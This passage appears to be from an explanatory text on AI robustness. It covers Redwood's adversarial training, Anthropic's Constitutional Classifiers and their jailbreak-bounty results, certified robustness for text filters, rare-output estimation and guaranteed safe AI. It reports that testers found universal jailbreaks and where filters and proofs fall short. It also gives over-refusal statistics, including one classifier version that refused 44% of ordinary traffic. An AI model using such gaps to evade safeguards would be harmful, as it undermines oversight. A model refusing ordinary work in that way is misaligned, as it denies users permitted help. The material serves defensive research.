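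The team blamed several of its own choices. It had told contractors to get the lowest possible score, so they wrote borderline cases instead of blatant ones. It updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could reuse the same tricks. Much of the apparent gain may have come from the classifier recognising the style of those examples, just as image classifiers can learn to resist one weak attack and remain vulnerable to others. The task also counted failures caused by simple misunderstanding, whereas the team mainly worries about catastrophes that take skill to cause, which a capable model could avoid just by not attempting them. The team therefore saw the result as evidence that robustness is hard to achieve, not that adversarial training can't work.

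### Safety classifiers trained on generated prompts

Language models can write far more training examples than the few thousand that Redwood's contractors could, and companies now use these examples to train classifiers that guard other models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this. The classifiers are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, even when a user tries a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets around a model's safeguards.

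1. People write a constitution, a list in plain language of the kinds of content to block and to allow. Acquiring restricted chemicals is on one list, for example, and explaining school chemistry is on the other.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless replies to them. The category supplies the label, as the requested class did for generated images.
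3. Another model removes any replies that turned out to be refusals.
4. Models translate, paraphrase and restyle the texts, and write new requests in the manner of known jailbreaks.
5. The trainers add harmless requests collected from contractors, to reduce false alarms.
6. They fine-tune one classifier to read requests and another to read replies. The second updates its score at every token, so it can stop a reply partway through.

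Detection generally improved with more generated data and with more kinds of rewriting. If a new threat appears, the trainers can change the constitution and generate a new training set.

Two versions of the system produced the headline results, and neither achieved all of them. Testers tried to break the first version, with a reward of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly every forbidden question in a field. The 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none got sufficiently detailed answers to all ten questions with a single approach. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have deployed it.

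The second version was practical. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports a test on 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts. With the classifiers, 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without them. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. The 4.4% figure is an average over attempts that Anthropic generated itself, so it has the same limits as any empirical robust accuracy. In a public trial that February, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to jailbreak the system. It held for five days, but by the seventh, four participants had obtained answers to all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

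The successor reads each reply together with the request that prompted it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation this requires by using two stages. The first is a linear probe, a weighted sum of values the guarded model already computes while writing its reply, so it adds very little. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The researchers compared four designs and counted an approach as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

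| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Refusals in ordinary traffic | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and reply read together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final design is clearly cheaper, adding only about 1% to the cost of running a model, according to Anthropic. The company also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% with the original system to 0.050%. But the rebuilt 2025 design had already cut the rate to 0.073%, so most of the drop came before the new architecture.

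The evidence on robustness is thinner. At the 2025 design's rate, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The rounds of testing also differed in the model behind the classifiers and partly in the questions and rewards. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final design in about 1,700 hours. But expert testers outside the bounty programme found some for the design with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and substantial effort. Adaptive testing has got past many published defences, and Cunningham and colleagues write that no defence is perfectly robust.

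### What can be certified for text

For text, proofs exist only for classifiers and limited edits. Jia and colleagues showed in 2019 how to cover word substitutions with interval bound propagation. Each word has a list of permitted replacements, and the network represents every word as a vector. The verifier uses the smallest box containing the permitted words' vectors as its starting interval and carries it through the network, as it would for an image. A 100-word film review with five choices per word has about 10⁷⁰ versions, and one calculation covers them all. The guarantee covers only the listed substitutions, not a new word order, an added sentence or an unlisted synonym.

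Insertions need a different argument. In 2023, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues proposed erasing parts of a prompt, running a safety filter on every shortened version, and refusing the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If someone appends up to d tokens to a harmful request that the filter flags, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the system is certain to refuse.

This takes d + 1 checks if the additions are at the end of a prompt. If they can be anywhere, the number grows quickly. A 100-token prompt with up to three added tokens needs 166,751 checks. More checks also mean more false refusals, because a harmless prompt has to pass every one. If the filter wrongly flags one text in a thousand and its errors are independent, 21 checks refuse about 2% of harmless prompts, while 166,751 checks refuse practically all of them.

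Randomized smoothing also has a version for text, in which the program deletes words at random instead of adding noise. Suppose it deletes each word with probability 0.9, and a classifier gives the same label to 99% of the shortened texts. If an attacker replaces r words, all of them disappear with probability 0.9ʳ, and what remains is then the same as before. The label's share of the vote is therefore at least

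$$0.99 - (1-0.9^{\,r})$$

This stays above one half for up to six replaced words. The model has to classify correctly from only a tenth of the input, which may be possible for a long review but is rarely possible for a one-line request.

None of these proofs covers a harmful request phrased in new words that the filter fails to recognise. They apply to a classifier's label, not to what a language model will write or what someone will do with the output. General-purpose verifiers don't provide these guarantees either, since the sentence classifiers in the 2026 verification competition were tiny.

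### Estimating very rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, take an approach between testing and proof. They ask how probable a failure is when inputs come from a stated distribution, rather than whether a failure exists. Random sampling can't estimate this probability for very rare failures, because it nearly always finds none.

They tested their methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as Python code or Spanish words, and the rare event was that the model ranked one particular token as the most likely to come next. To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

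Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution q that makes the event more common, then corrects for the alteration. If p is the original distribution and t the target token,

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}\big[M(x)=t\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{M(x)=t\}\right]$$

The indicator **1** is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. Suppose the event has a probability of one in 100 million under p and one in ten under q. Each occurrence then counts for 0.0000001 on average, and a few hundred samples can give a fair estimate. The method still has to find inputs that cause the event, which can be impossible. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, yet that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

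An alternative method, activation extrapolation, estimates how often a model produces a target token without needing to find an input that triggers it. One version records the model's final internal values on a set of inputs and splits the values for each input into two uncorrelated parts, one of which lies in a direction that favours the target token. It then combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this gives 4.3 billion artificial cases. The estimate is the share of these cases that produce the target token. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated values can still be dependent.

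Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because training a model to lower an extrapolated estimate might remove failures that nobody can trigger in advance, which is also the aim of relaxed adversarial training. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, since it uses inputs that already cause the failure.

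In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's earlier comparison had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates and added a method that approaches the rare event in stages. It starts with typical internal values, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If a tenth are kept at each stage, the method can estimate a probability of one in a billion in nine stages.

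The staged method was usually closer to the truth than extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. Extrapolation tended to overestimate, so it did better when underestimates carried a much heavier penalty, as they might in a safety audit. The staged method relies on a fitted model of the internal values, and some of its estimates were far too low where that model fit poorly.

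Single tokens from tiny models are very different from the failures that matter. Parulekar and Liu describe two lines of work on more realistic cases. Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model would give a harmful reply to one fixed request by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference between the two. Jones and colleagues (2025) use extreme-value statistics and a small set of queries to forecast how risks grow at the scale of real use.

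An estimate of failure probability also holds only for its stated input distribution. If no input is more than k times as likely in real use as in that distribution, the failure probability in real use is at most k times as high. For example, if the estimate is one in a billion and k is 1,000, the upper limit is one in a million. An attacker who chooses the prompt can make a very rare input certain, which makes k too large for the limit to be useful.

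### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes proving statements about a system's effects on the world. In this framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, for example that the chance of harm is below ε.

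This addresses the main shortcoming of certificates for small edits, which is that they don't cover consequences. A verifier could check each program or plan that the network proposes and reject those without a proof, which would avoid having to prove anything about a huge network's weights. The idea is most convincing where engineers already write specifications, as they do for computer chips and some software.

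Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such proofs will not soon give strong guarantees against most physical threats. A proof is about symbols, so how well it applies to the world depends on how accurately those symbols describe it. Nobody can model a human body in enough detail to prove that a new molecule is harmless, or measure the starting conditions that such a model would need. If a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important, the overall limit is about 1%. Shah's objection about specifications also applies here.

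Supporters can answer that the world model may include its own uncertainty, and that weaker guarantees in narrow fields would still be better than tests alone. They also expect AI to do much of the modelling and proving. Dickson doubted that this help would come in time, but AI has begun to help with proofs. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely autonomously, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The labour of writing proofs is therefore a weaker objection than it was in 2024. The result does less to address difficulties with the framework's other two parts, the specification and the world model, because Fermat's theorem already had an exact statement and needed no model of the physical world.
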